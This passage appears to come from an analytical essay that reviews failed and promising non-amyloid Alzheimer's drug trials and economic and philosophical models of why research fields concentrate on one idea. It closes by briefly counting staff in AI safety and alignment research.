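Ruth Itzhaki's herpes idea got its first clinical trial in 2018, 27 years after she found the virus in patients' brains. NIH funded it with the Alzheimer's Association, which had once refused Itzhaki a fellowship. D. P. Devanand of Columbia University and his colleagues recruited 120 people with early Alzheimer's and antibodies to a herpes simplex virus. Half took valacyclovir, a common treatment for cold sores and genital herpes, and half took a placebo.

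In *Valacyclovir Treatment of Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (2026), people on valacyclovir worsened by 10.86 points on a 70-point cognitive scale over 78 weeks, compared with 6.92 points for people on placebo. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 1.03 to 6.83 points in favour of placebo, excludes a benefit on that scale. It is less certain that the drug does harm, because the groups did not clearly differ in daily functioning or on scans of amyloid and tau.

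The earlier evidence had looked much better. *Immune modulation to treat Alzheimer's disease* describes a study of 32 people in which four weeks of valacyclovir improved scores on a short cognitive test among infected carriers of APOE4. *Herpes simplex virus infection and Alzheimer's disease* cites Taiwanese insurance records in which people treated for herpes had a 90.8 per cent lower risk of dementia than untreated people. An effect that large should have made researchers suspicious, since hardly any drug prevents nine-tenths of a common disease. The records did not include APOE4 status, most of the dementia cases were not Alzheimer's, and people who get treatment probably differ in many other ways from those who don't.

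An editorial published with the trial concluded that it is now reasonable to assume reactivated herpes does not contribute to Alzheimer's symptoms, according to Scimex's *Cold sore drug shows no benefit for early Alzheimer's disease*. Devanand was more cautious, saying in Columbia University's *Antiviral Treatment Fails to Slow Early-Stage Alzheimer’s* that nobody knows whether long-term treatment could prevent the disease. The participants' antibodies showed only that they had once caught the virus, as 60 to 70 per cent of Americans have, and it may have been dormant in many participants. Supporters of the herpes idea now have to test these possibilities, which are the same kinds of auxiliary assumption that amyloid's defenders relied on.

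### Drugs against inflammation

Raymond Tesi, who had struggled to interest companies in inflammation, eventually tested a drug, XPro1595, through his own company, INmune Bio. The drug blocks the free-floating form of TNF, a protein that promotes inflammation, but spares the form attached to cells, which helps maintain and repair neurons. *MINDFuL* (Jaeger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind the trial. Malú Tansey, whose senior colleague had dismissed inflammation in 2002, is a co-author.

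The company enrolled 208 people with early Alzheimer's and signs of inflammation. Tesi told investors that the trial would show "what happens in Alzheimer's disease when you properly target neuroinflammation", according to Fierce Biotech's *INmune flunks phase 2 Alzheimer's trial, focuses on subgroup efficacy*. After 24 weeks, patients on the drug did no better on cognitive tests than patients on placebo. pharmaphorum's *INmune Bio slumps on midstage fail for Alzheimer's drug* gives an effect size of 0.05 in favour of placebo, which is close to zero.

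INmune now emphasises a subgroup of patients with mild disease and inflammation, in which most measures favoured the drug, and is planning a phase 3 trial, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). The company had defined this subgroup in its protocol, which is better than finding one afterwards. But solanezumab also looked promising in mild patients until a larger trial that enrolled only such patients failed.

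Researchers had tried anti-inflammatory drugs long before XPro1595. *Neuroinflammation in Alzheimer's disease* lists failures with prednisone, etanercept and neflamapimod, and a prevention trial in which naproxen and celecoxib did not improve cognition. Paul Aisen, who later defended the field's focus on amyloid, led the prednisone trial and published it in 2000. So researchers tested some anti-inflammatory drugs even in the years when supporters of the inflammation idea found it hardest to get grants.

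In 2013 the idea gained its own genetic support when researchers found that variants of TREM2, the gene for a receptor on the brain's immune cells, raise the risk of Alzheimer's. Alector and AbbVie developed AL002, an antibody that activates the receptor. Guth reports that the antibody reached its target but did not help patients or change any marker of amyloid, tau or nerve damage. Nivisnebart, a drug from Alector and GSK that acts on a related pathway, failed in April 2026.

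### Diabetes drugs and bryostatin

Semaglutide had the largest trials of any recent rival. People with diabetes who took drugs of this type seemed to develop dementia less often, and some scientists had argued since 2005 that Alzheimer's is a kind of diabetes of the brain. Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide against placebo in two trials, EVOKE and EVOKE+, with 3,808 participants in total. Guth reports that some biomarkers improved but cognition did not. Semaglutide's failure is the most convincing among the rivals, because trials of this size would almost certainly have detected a benefit as large as lecanemab's.

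An older diabetes drug, pioglitazone, had already failed in a trial with 3,494 participants, the largest in Guth's table. The sponsor gave the drug to healthy older people to see whether it would delay the first symptoms. This result makes it harder to blame late treatment for every failure of a drug that doesn't target amyloid.

Alkon's own drug has not supported his claim either. Bryostatin missed the main goal of two phase 2 trials, one in 2019, a few months after Begley's article appeared, and one in 2022. Simufilam, which acts on another target, also failed.

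### Diranersen, the strongest rival so far

Tau is the most obvious alternative target, because tau tangles match symptoms much better than amyloid plaques do. Companies first tried antibodies, which mainly catch tau outside neurons, although the tangles form inside them. Guth lists several, including gosuranemab, tilavonemab and semorinemab, and none has become a treatment. Johnson & Johnson ended its trial of another, posdinemab, in November 2025.

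Diranersen works earlier in the process, by reducing the amount of tau that cells make. It is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand that binds to the RNA copy of the tau gene. Doctors inject it into the spinal fluid. Biogen tested it in a phase 2 trial called CELIA, which randomly assigned 416 people with early Alzheimer's to one of three doses or placebo. Biogen (2026) announced the 76-week results in July. *Anti-Tau Agent Diranersen Slows Cognitive Decline Across Multiple Endpoints* (Meglio, 2026) adds how many people completed the trial.

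| | 60 mg every 6 months | 115 mg every 6 months | 115 mg every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 60 | 115 | 116 |
| Less decline than placebo on the CDR-SB | 0.54 points (26%) | 0.28 points (14%) | 0.18 points (9%) |
| Less decline on the ADAS-Cog13, a cognitive test | 42% | 32% | 29% |
| Less decline on the MMSE, a shorter test | 50% | 34% | 38% |
| Completed the trial | 86.7% | 83.5% | 74.1% |

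The drug lowered tau, as it was designed to. Levels in the spinal fluid fell by 50 to 65 per cent, and scans showed less tau throughout the brain. But the trial did not show that higher doses slow decline more (p = 0.21), which was its main goal. The benefit on the CDR-SB shrank as the dose rose. On a separate scale of daily functioning, no dose did better than placebo.

The result for the lowest dose is weak evidence. Only 60 people received it, about half as many as received each of the other doses, so chance could move their average further. If scores varied as much as they did in lecanemab's trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 0.54 points runs from about −0.2 to 1.3. Biogen also made 18 comparisons, testing three doses against placebo on six scales, and Meglio's p-values of 0.01 and 0.02 for the two cognitive tests are not adjusted for this. The best of several noisy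 results will usually look better than it really is. If the doses work equally well, the average across all treated patients, only 0.29 points, is a better estimate.

The doses also ranked in the reverse of the order one would expect if lowering tau slows the disease. In May 2026 Biogen could not explain this, according to BioCentury's *Biogen finds Alzheimer’s path for tau ASO despite mixed data* (2026). Perhaps the lowest dose already reduces tau as much as is useful, and higher doses only add side effects. Some patients had spells of confusion after injections, and those on the highest dose were the most likely to drop out. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed to account for a result nobody predicted. Biogen reasoned the same way about aducanumab when it blamed dosing for the worse of two trials. This time, however, it is planning a phase 3 trial.

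In November Biogen (2026) reported that the advantage of the lowest dose had grown to 1.09 points, or 38 per cent, after 96 weeks. By then the trial was no longer blinded and everyone could take the drug. The comparison group consisted of people from the placebo group who had received at most one dose of the drug.

Biogen's percentages imply that the placebo group had worsened by about 2.1 points at 76 weeks and 2.9 at 96, and the treated group by about 1.5 and 1.8. In those last 20 weeks, the treated group declined more slowly than before and the placebo group declined faster. Diranersen could explain the slower decline, but the placebo group had barely received any, so it can't explain their faster one. Their decline may have sped up naturally as the disease advanced, but chance, dropouts or the end of blinding could also have widened the gap. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*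 (Volpe, 2026) quotes an outside neurologist, Hanul Bhandari, who called the results encouraging if confirmed but said they needed replication.

Laura Nisenbaum of the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation said in ADDF's *New Diranersen Data at CTAD Mark Continued Progress Toward Combination Therapies* (2026) that the CELIA trial of diranersen gave the first evidence from a randomised trial that lowering tau may slow cognitive decline. If phase 3 succeeds, diranersen will be the strongest evidence that the field neglected a good target. Success would not refute the amyloid hypothesis, because in most versions of it amyloid does harm largely by causing tau to spread. It is also unclear whether more grants would have produced the drug much sooner, because it depends on antisense technology. The first antisense drug to have a large effect on a disease of the nervous system, nusinersen for spinal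 muscular atrophy, won US approval only in December 2016.

### Shingles vaccines and lithium

Two findings from 2025 are still worth pursuing. The first concerns shingles, a disease caused by a relative of the herpes simplex virus. When Wales introduced a shingles vaccine in 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible and people born earlier never became eligible. Pascal Geldsetzer of Stanford University and his colleagues compared people born just before and just after that date. About half of the eligible group got vaccinated and almost none of the other group did, but there was no other reason to expect the groups to differ. The team estimated in *Nature* that the vaccine cut new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years.

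This is much better evidence than the Taiwanese records, because people do not choose their date of birth. But the confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 33 per cent, and the study counted diagnoses of any dementia, not just Alzheimer's confirmed by biomarkers. The vaccine might work by suppressing the virus or by changing the immune system more generally. A randomised trial could test the effect directly, but nobody has completed one.

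The lithium finding comes from the laboratory of Bruce Yankner at Harvard, who co-wrote the 1989 paper on the stub of APP with Rachael Neve. His team measured 27 metals in brain tissue and found that lithium, which the brain contains in tiny amounts, was the only one clearly depleted both in people with mild impairment and in those with Alzheimer's. Plaques seemed to trap it. Mice on a low-lithium diet developed more plaques and tau pathology and had worse memory, while lithium orotate, a form that plaques trap less, protected them. These results are mostly from mice, and mouse results have misled the field many times. They also don't clearly support either side of the dispute, because on this account amyloid does part of its damage by removing lithium.

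### Was the disease too hard, or were the rivals starved?

Alzheimer's may be so hard to treat that broader funding would have changed little. Guth counts 321 trials outside amyloid and tau, nearly all of which failed, and argues that they should have done better if the focus on amyloid had been the only problem.

The number of trials makes that argument look stronger than it is. Only 110 of the 321 trials tested identifiable rival mechanisms. Another 93 tested drugs meant only to relieve symptoms, and 118 belong to Guth's mixed "other" category. The rival mechanisms could also be as good as amyloid and still have produced no successful drug. Amyloid produced only two modestly successful drugs in roughly 153 trials, or about 1.3 per cent. If the rival trials had the same success rate and were independent, there would be a 24 per cent chance that all 110 failed, and a 75 per cent chance that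 all 22 trials on inflammation did.

Many of their trials were also too small to find a modest effect. Lecanemab's benefit on the CDR-SB was about 0.19 standard deviations, and a trial needs about 870 patients for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. INmune's trial had 208 patients, which lowers the chance to under 30 per cent, so a drug as good as lecanemab would probably have failed in it.

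On the other reading, the rivals did badly because reviewers had held back the basic research that good trials depend on. *Rethinking Anti-Inflammatory Therapy in Alzheimer's Disease* points out that few of the older trials selected patients by biomarkers or checked whether the drug had reached its target. More recently, AL002 reached its target but no marker of the disease changed, which suggests that its developers did not yet know what activating TREM2 does in a patient's brain. By contrast, amyloid researchers spent decades and a lot of money learning how to clear plaque thoroughly, and many of their drugs failed along the way.

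This reading fits some rivals much better than others. Semaglutide had a rich backer in Novo Nordisk, and its two trials averaged about 1,900 participants, slightly more than the successful trials of lecanemab and donanemab. XPro1595 was tested with the kind of patient selection that the older trials lacked. Some ideas were also neglected for reasons unrelated to amyloid. Valacyclovir has been available as a cheap generic since 2009, so no company could have made much money by proving that it worked. Lithium has the same problem. Public funders and charities were the only realistic backers for such ideas, so rejection by their reviewers did more damage.

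The herpes trial is the clearest test of Alkon's claim, because the drug already existed when the Alzheimer's Association turned Itzhaki down in 2004. Someone could have started a similar trial then and had the result more than ten years earlier, but the drug would very likely still have shown no benefit. Researchers could then have moved on sooner to prevention or to other infections, but patients would not have been 10 or 15 years ahead.

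The Transmitter's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* rejects the search for a single cause. It argues that inflammation, damaged blood vessels, poor glucose use and overactive neurons interact with amyloid, in a mix that varies by patient. It also argues that the alternatives to amyloid still receive less money and attention. If the causes do interact this way, testing more targets one at a time would have brought more failures, and the field's real mistake was to look for a single cause. The theory will be hard to test until its supporters say which patients should respond to which treatment.

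Better evidence could separate these explanations over the next decade. Basic research from the years when NIH's dementia budget was growing fast should now be producing drugs, and most drugs now in trials have targets other than amyloid and tau. If rival ideas with solid biology start to succeed in large trials, the case that they were underfunded will look much stronger. If they keep failing even after researchers have confirmed the right patients, the right target and an adequate dose, the disease is probably just hard to treat. NIH could also use its old grant applications to study whether ideas that won early funding did better in trials than equally promising ones that didn't.

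### A wrong bet or too large a bet

Alkon's complaint combines two criticisms of the field, that amyloid was the wrong target and that it received too much of the effort. The second could be true even if amyloid was the best target available.

Suppose a funder has ten equal grants to award. Amyloid research has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a treatment with five grants and 45 per cent with nine, because the later projects mostly repeat the earlier ones. The rivals together have a 3 per cent chance with one grant and 15 per cent with five. If amyloid gets nine grants and the rivals get one, the chance of at least one treatment is 47 per cent. An even split raises it to 49 per cent, although amyloid is by far the better idea. The numbers are invented, but they show why neither amyloid's eventual success nor the rivals' failure would prove whether the field had divided its money well.

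The approved antibodies make it hard to argue that amyloid was simply the wrong target. There is better evidence that drug companies, at least, invested too much in it. They ran the five very large trials of BACE inhibitors at the same time, and all five failed in much the same way. The field learned very little from the fifth trial that it had not learned from the first four. That trial had more than 2,000 participants, enough for about 18 trials the size of the one that tested valacyclovir. The company that funded the fifth trial would never have spent the money on a generic antiviral, but a public funder could have run several antiviral trials of that smaller size for far less, and in the 2000s none did.

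## What makes a research field concentrate on one idea?

Each company behind the five BACE trials backed the most promising target it knew of, and nobody planned the trials as a single programme. Economists and philosophers have modelled how people can divide a field's effort badly even when each makes a defensible choice. The cause differs across three of these models: tools that improve with use, researchers who all pick the method that looks best, and early results that spread too quickly. Studies of grant panels and journals offer some evidence on which of these causes matter.

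### Tools that improve with use

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that get better as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A railway gains more from a width of track that many connecting railways also use, so a width's early lead tends to grow.

In a simple version of Arthur's model, newcomers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but they also care how many people already use each. If that preference counts as much as five existing users, someone who prefers B will choose A once A leads by more than five, and from then on everybody chooses A. With these made-up numbers, one technology takes over after an average of 36 newcomers, and each is equally likely to win. If one well-funded laboratory trains three people in A before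 anyone else arrives, A's chance of winning rises to 75 per cent.

Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that the winning technology need not be the more efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily dislodge it. Expectations can make lock-in worse, because someone who expects a technology to win has a reason to choose it before it has a lead. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, emphasises that small accidents do not always average out over time, whereas they would if each newcomer ignored the others.

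Research has increasing returns too. By the 2000s a student who wanted to study amyloid could use mice that developed plaques, antibodies that detected amyloid-beta, and an adviser who knew how to use both, while a student who suspected a virus would probably have had to develop more of her own methods. Since 2021 amyloid drugs have also had an accepted surrogate endpoint, which rival drugs lack.

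Researchers who have already specialised are also at a disadvantage when they change direction. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues (2025) used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their own earlier work. The further they moved, the less influential their new work was on average, and this penalty has grown over the past five decades. People whose work is going badly may be more likely to move, which would exaggerate the penalty. But Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed researchers into new areas.

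Amyloid's early lead came from strong genetic evidence, so chance explains it poorly. Increasing returns better explain why the lead lasted. A field can choose an idea for good reasons, build its tools and training around it, and then find it hard to leave when the evidence weakens. The comparison with railways is limited, because a track gauge cannot turn out to be false. Unlike the newcomers in Arthur's model, researchers keep getting evidence about whether their idea is right.

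### Dividing researchers between two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) asks whether a field of perfectly rational scientists would divide its effort well. He imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between two theories of burning. The evidence favours the old theory by 51 to 49 until an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier gives the new theory the same narrow lead. If every chemist works on whichever theory has more support, the whole profession switches theories within days over a tiny difference. Anyone responsible for chemistry as a whole would have wanted some people working on each theory throughout.

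Kitcher accepts that scientists can believe one theory and work on another, but he thinks the same problem then arises over which theory to work on. A scientist who cares about her own chance of finding the truth should normally work on the theory she believes. She has a reason to work on a theory she considers weaker only if she takes into account what other scientists are working on.

The cost of ignoring other people's choices is easy to calculate in a small example. Suppose that 100 researchers can use two methods, at most one of which is right. If n people use the first method and m use the second, the chances of success are:

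first method: 0.6n / (n + 20)

second method: 0.3m / (m + 20)

The chance of success is at most 60 per cent for the first method and 30 per cent for the second. Each method reaches half of its maximum with 20 people, and after that each extra person helps less than the one before. At most one method can be right, so we can add the two chances to get the chance that one of them succeeds.

| Researchers on each method | First succeeds | Second succeeds | Either succeeds |
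|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 73 and 27 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 62 and 38 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The first method is better for any given number of people, so researchers who consider only the quality of the methods will all choose it. But the hundredth person on the first method adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the field's chance of success, while the first person on the second adds 1.4. The best split is about 62 to 38, but an even split is almost as good, so the exact division matters much less than having enough people on each method.

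Kitcher finds that a field of selfish researchers may do better than a field of high-minded ones. Suppose 100 researchers care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. If all of them use the first method, each has a 0.5 per cent chance of the prize. Someone who switches to the second method has a 1.4 per cent chance, because she would share the prize with nobody. Others follow her until the two methods offer equal chances, with about 73 researchers on the first and 27 on the second. The field then has a 64 per cent chance of success, only slightly below the best possible.

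Slightly too many of the selfish researchers still choose the first method. They compare their share of the credit under each method and ignore that joining the larger group mostly takes credit from colleagues who would have succeeded without them.

Michael Strevens used a similar argument to defend the way science gives credit. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the recognition, even if someone else was only a month behind. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) argues that this seemingly unfair rule directs effort efficiently when a second success would bring society little extra benefit. Researchers have less reason to join a crowded race if only the winner will be rewarded.

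*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes published discoveries are reliable. If only the first person to make a discovery gets credit, nobody has a reason to check the result. The history of Aβ∗56 fits this objection well, because many laboratories failed to find this amyloid cluster and did not publish their failures.

Races for credit can also lower the quality of the work. Hill and Stein predict in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects will attract the most competitors, who will rush to finish first. They tested this in structural biology, where scientists submit protein structures, or shapes, to a database that also records objective measures of quality. The structures that had looked most promising in advance attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but did lower-quality work. The pattern was weaker among scientists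 whose jobs depended less on publishing first. So even when competition spreads people across a field, it may produce poor work on the most popular questions.

### Where credit fails to spread people out

Kitcher's result depends heavily on researchers knowing roughly how good each method is. Suppose everyone thinks the second method could never have more than a 10 per cent chance of success, when the real maximum is 30. A researcher considering a switch would expect a 0.48 per cent chance of the prize, less than the 0.5 per cent she already has, so nobody switches and the field's chance of success stays at 50 per cent.

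A central planner with the same mistaken belief would do much better. To maximise the field's chance of success, she would still put about 21 people on the second method, because the last 21 people on the first would add so little. The real chance of success would then be 63 per cent. A shared misjudgement can therefore leave an idea with no researchers, even when the people who hold that mistaken belief should want some to work on it for the field's sake.

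An unpopular method may also need a critical mass of researchers. Kitcher considers methods that yield little at first, improve quickly as people join, and then stop improving. Suppose that each method reaches its maximum chance of success with 30 people, and that the maximums are still 60 and 30 per cent. If all 100 researchers use the first method, each has a 0.6 per cent chance of the prize. By Kitcher's formula, a researcher who switched alone would have about a 0.1 per cent chance, but eight who switched together would have nearly 0.7 per cent each. Others would then gain by following them, until the field settled near 67 to 33, which would raise its chance of success from 60 to 90 per cent.

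A field can fall into this trap without anyone suppressing a rival idea, because each researcher is right to stay with the dominant idea even though a small group would be right to leave it together. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can help a field escape, because their students follow when they change direction. Ruth Itzhaki's work on herpes had far fewer people behind it than such a laboratory for most of the years she struggled to publish.

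Unlike real researchers, Kitcher's can also change methods without asking anybody for money. An ambitious scientist may see that few people are working on infection and that success would make her famous, but she can't start the project if a study section won't fund it.

### How early results can end the search

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, showed in models published in 2007 and 2010 that sharing results too quickly can also concentrate a field. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the earlier model using doctors who choose between two drugs. They know that the old drug works half the time. The new one works either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time, and they do not know which. Suppose it is really the better drug. The model then runs in rounds:

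1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better.
2. If her belief is above 0.5, she gives the new drug to 1,000 patients. Otherwise she uses the old drug and learns nothing about the new one.
3. She looks at her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with, and updates her belief by Bayes's rule.
4. The doctors repeat this until all of them have given up on the new drug or all of them are almost certain that it is better.

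If s of the 1,000 patients recover, the update is:

new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(2s − 1,000)

Now suppose that one doctor has bad luck and only 480 of her patients recover, which happens about one time in ten even though the new drug is better. After her report, doctors lower their odds that the new drug is better by 15 per cent, and anyone whose belief was between 0.50 and 0.54 returns to the old drug. Those doctors stop producing evidence about the new drug, which makes the mistake harder to correct. If every doctor returns to the old drug, no more evidence arrives and the mistake is permanent.

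The damage a bad report does depends on how many doctors hear it. If every doctor is in contact with all the others, it reaches everyone at once. If they form a ring and each hears from only two neighbours, most never see it and carry on testing. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the right drug. Stubbornness has a similar effect, because doctors with strong initial beliefs do not give up after one bad report. A field whose members were both stubborn and badly informed might never agree, since nobody would hear enough evidence to change her mind.

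Rosenstock and her colleagues Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times each. Having fewer connections helped only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and very similar drugs. With ten researchers and 1,000 patients each, the ring was less than 2 percentage points more reliable than the fully connected group when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and it had no advantage at 52.5 per cent and above. With 100 researchers and the original drugs, the ring always found the better drug and the fully connected group found it in 99.12 per cent of runs, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20.

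Other assumptions can reverse the result. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a model in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. If the researchers do this often enough, the group does better when everyone shares everything. Better connections also help in a model where some members only promote their own view, a assumption that reasonably describes some industry-funded research.

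Zollman's main historical example has also fared badly. According to Zollman, doctors abandoned the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers because one misleading study reached all of them. In that study, published in 1954, a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but his method could not reliably detect the relevant kind. Thirty years later Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was the main cause of ulcers, for which they won a Nobel Prize.

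Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published between 1943 and 1953, to see what doctors had been writing before Palmer. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, only one of them in any detail, while 145 contained "acid" or a word built from it. Doctors had already dropped the bacterial explanation, so Palmer could not have persuaded them to abandon it. The search omitted papers in other languages and depended on how a database had labelled the papers, but the difference is so large that better labelling would probably not change the conclusion.

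Radomski and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the neglect. Early researchers blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. During the Second World War, doctors saw many ulcers among soldiers and increasingly blamed stress. Surgeons also had some success with an operation that reduced stomach acid by cutting a nerve. This sounds more like Arthur's explanation than Zollman's, because treatments aimed at acid worked well enough to attract more work on acid, and nobody working on bacteria had a treatment that worked as well.

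The Alzheimer's evidence does not fit Zollman's model well either. In his model, researchers give up too easily after disappointing results, but companies testing amyloid drugs tended to persist. The model may apply better to inflammation, where early failed trials could have discouraged researchers even though the evidence was weak. But the BACE trials and Aβ∗56 point to the opposite problem, because bad news about both spread too slowly.

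### How grant reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

Reviewers matter most for research that has no commercial sponsor. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022) argues that grants are probably better than alternatives such as patents and prizes for supporting early, exploratory science. If reviewers favour what they already know, the ideas that depend most on grants will suffer most.

The best evidence from NIH suggests that reviewers favour their own areas but also judge them better. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) studied nearly 100,000 applications from 1992 to 2005. She counted an applicant as close to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. NIH's review panels (study sections) have permanent and temporary members with similar expertise, but the permanent members have more influence. Li could therefore compare applicants who had the same number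 of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones.

Applicants close to permanent members of NIH review panels were somewhat more likely to win funding than their proposals deserved. But these members were also better at telling good proposals from bad ones in their own area. Li judged quality by the publications and citations that later came from the proposed work, including work that NIH had declined to fund. The benefits of the members' expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so panels of impartial outsiders might have made worse decisions.

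Li's measure of quality is less reliable in a field that one idea dominates. If most Alzheimer's researchers work on amyloid, an amyloid paper will be cited more than an equally good paper on infection. Reviewers who prefer amyloid proposals will then seem to be good judges of quality, even if they are only predicting what their colleagues will cite. Her result is good evidence about NIH as a whole, but it may not hold for the panels that rejected Nikolaos Robakis or George Perry.

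In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, by contrast, reviewers gave lower scores to grant proposals close to their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 142 researchers to score 15 of the 150 proposals each, with the applicants' names hidden. The team identified novel proposals by looking for combinations of topics that had not appeared together in earlier papers.

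These two studies seem to disagree about whether reviewers favour their own area. One possible reason is that NIH reviewers knew whose work they were judging and argued about it in a meeting, while the Harvard reviewers scored anonymous proposals alone. An expert may see more faults in a proposal from her own area but still speak up for people whose work she respects. If so, NIH reviewers were partly favouring people, and hiding names would reduce that favouritism but would not help novel ideas.

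The Harvard result on novelty supports the dissenters' complaint more directly, but it does not prove that the reviewers were wrong, because most highly novel proposals may fail. To show that the reviewers were wrong, someone would have to fund the proposals they rejected and see what happened.

Discussion among reviewers can hurt an unusual proposal's chances. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Jacqueline Lane, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments in which 369 reviewers scored 97 proposals and then saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Rachael Neve described how the Alzheimer's Association made paired reviewers agree on a score. If its reviewers reacted the same way, this practice probably favoured the lower score.

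### Star scientists and large fields

Prominent people can discourage newcomers without rejecting anyone's grant. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They looked at how research areas changed after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active, and compared those areas with similar ones whose leaders were still alive. An unexpected death makes a useful test because it changes who leads an area without changing what anyone knows about the science.

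After the deaths, the star's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the area, while people who had never worked with the star published about 9 per cent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of the newcomers came from outside the area, so they could apparently have contributed earlier but had chosen not to.

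Few of the stars held positions that let them block rivals when they died, such as journal editorships or seats on NIH panels. Newcomers were less likely to enter a field if the star's close collaborators held such positions, or if the remaining researchers formed a tight group with shared views. This fits Sharon Begley's account of amyloid, in which shared convictions mattered more than any one person. The 9 per cent rise is an average over many areas of biology and is too small to suggest that leaders normally keep a field closed.

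A field's size could have a similar effect. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a subject produced more papers, citations went more heavily to papers that were already highly cited, and new papers were less likely to become highly cited. In electrical engineering, for example, the most cited 1 per cent of papers received about 9 per cent of citations when the subject produced 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 per cent when it produced 100,000.

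Chu and Evans think readers faced with too many papers fall back on the ones everybody knows, which leaves less attention for new ideas. Their evidence is correlational, and the subjects that grew also changed in other ways. Citations are also only an indirect measure of what people work on. Alzheimer's research is a partial counterexample, because amyloid's share of the drugs in trials fell after NIH's dementia budget grew. Growth in the number of papers may concentrate attention on a few famous ones, while extra money lets reviewers fund proposals that would otherwise have just missed out.

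### The case for concentration

In the same models, concentrating on one idea can be the right choice when a field has few researchers. Dividing the 100 researchers in the example raised the chance of success because the first method had more people than it could use well. With only nine researchers, all of them should use the first method. A new or poorly funded field can therefore do well to ignore its second-best idea for a while, and a panel might have been right to do so in 1992 even if the same choice would have been wrong in 2019.

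Concentration is also better when a method needs a very large effort. Suppose each method in Kitcher's critical-mass example needs 100 people instead of 30 to reach its maximum. An even split would then give the field a 45 per cent chance of success, compared with 60 per cent if everyone worked on the first method. Clearing plaque from the brain, which took decades, may have been a problem of this kind. A field that had divided its money among ten ideas might not have finished any of them.

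Confidence matters as well. In Kitcher's model of competing theories, the best outcome is that everyone works on the true theory from the start, and the worst is that everyone works on the false one. Dividing the field is a compromise, and it pays off only if the true theory eventually overcomes its problems. The condition for dividing it is:

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the chances that each theory is true, and p is the chance that the true one will overcome its problems if enough people work on it. u₁ is the value of having everyone work on the true theory, and u₂ is the value of settling the question with a divided field. If u₂ is half of u₁ and the theories are 55 and 45 per cent likely, the field should divide as long as p is above 20 per cent. If one theory is more than 75 per cent likely, the field should never divide. Many Alzheimer's researchers in the 1990s were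 probably at least that confident about amyloid. By this calculation they were right to concentrate if their confidence was justified, which depends on how strong the genetic evidence was for ordinary patients.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because Kitcher assumes that only one theory can be right. In Alzheimer's disease, amyloid, tau and inflammation could all contribute, and a treatment aimed at any of them could help, so work on tau or inflammation is useful even if amyloid is the main cause. Kitcher also counts effort on a false theory as wasted, but tools and data from a failed programme are often useful elsewhere.

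*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) warns that the mechanisms that keep scientists working on different theories can also delay agreement once one theory has succeeded. That delay harms patients, as it would have harmed people with ulcers if doctors had kept debating whether bacteria were the cause long after antibiotics worked. A field needs variety that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends, but nobody working in the field can tell exactly when it should end.

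The argument that good ideas need people who persist through early failures is the hardest to judge, because supporters of any failing programme can make it. Anti-amyloid antibodies failed for more than a decade before lecanemab slowed decline, so researchers who followed only the early trial results would have stopped too soon. The argument is more convincing when each attempt fixes a fault that the last one revealed, as the later antibodies did by clearing more plaque.

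## How concentrated is AI alignment research?

AI alignment research is small enough that it might benefit from some concentration. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time staff at organisations doing technical work on AI safety, and about 500 more working on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. The same author estimated about 300 and 100 for 2022. Most available figures are for AI safety as a whole, which also includes work on deliberate misuse and computer security, so they are only a rough guide to alignment.

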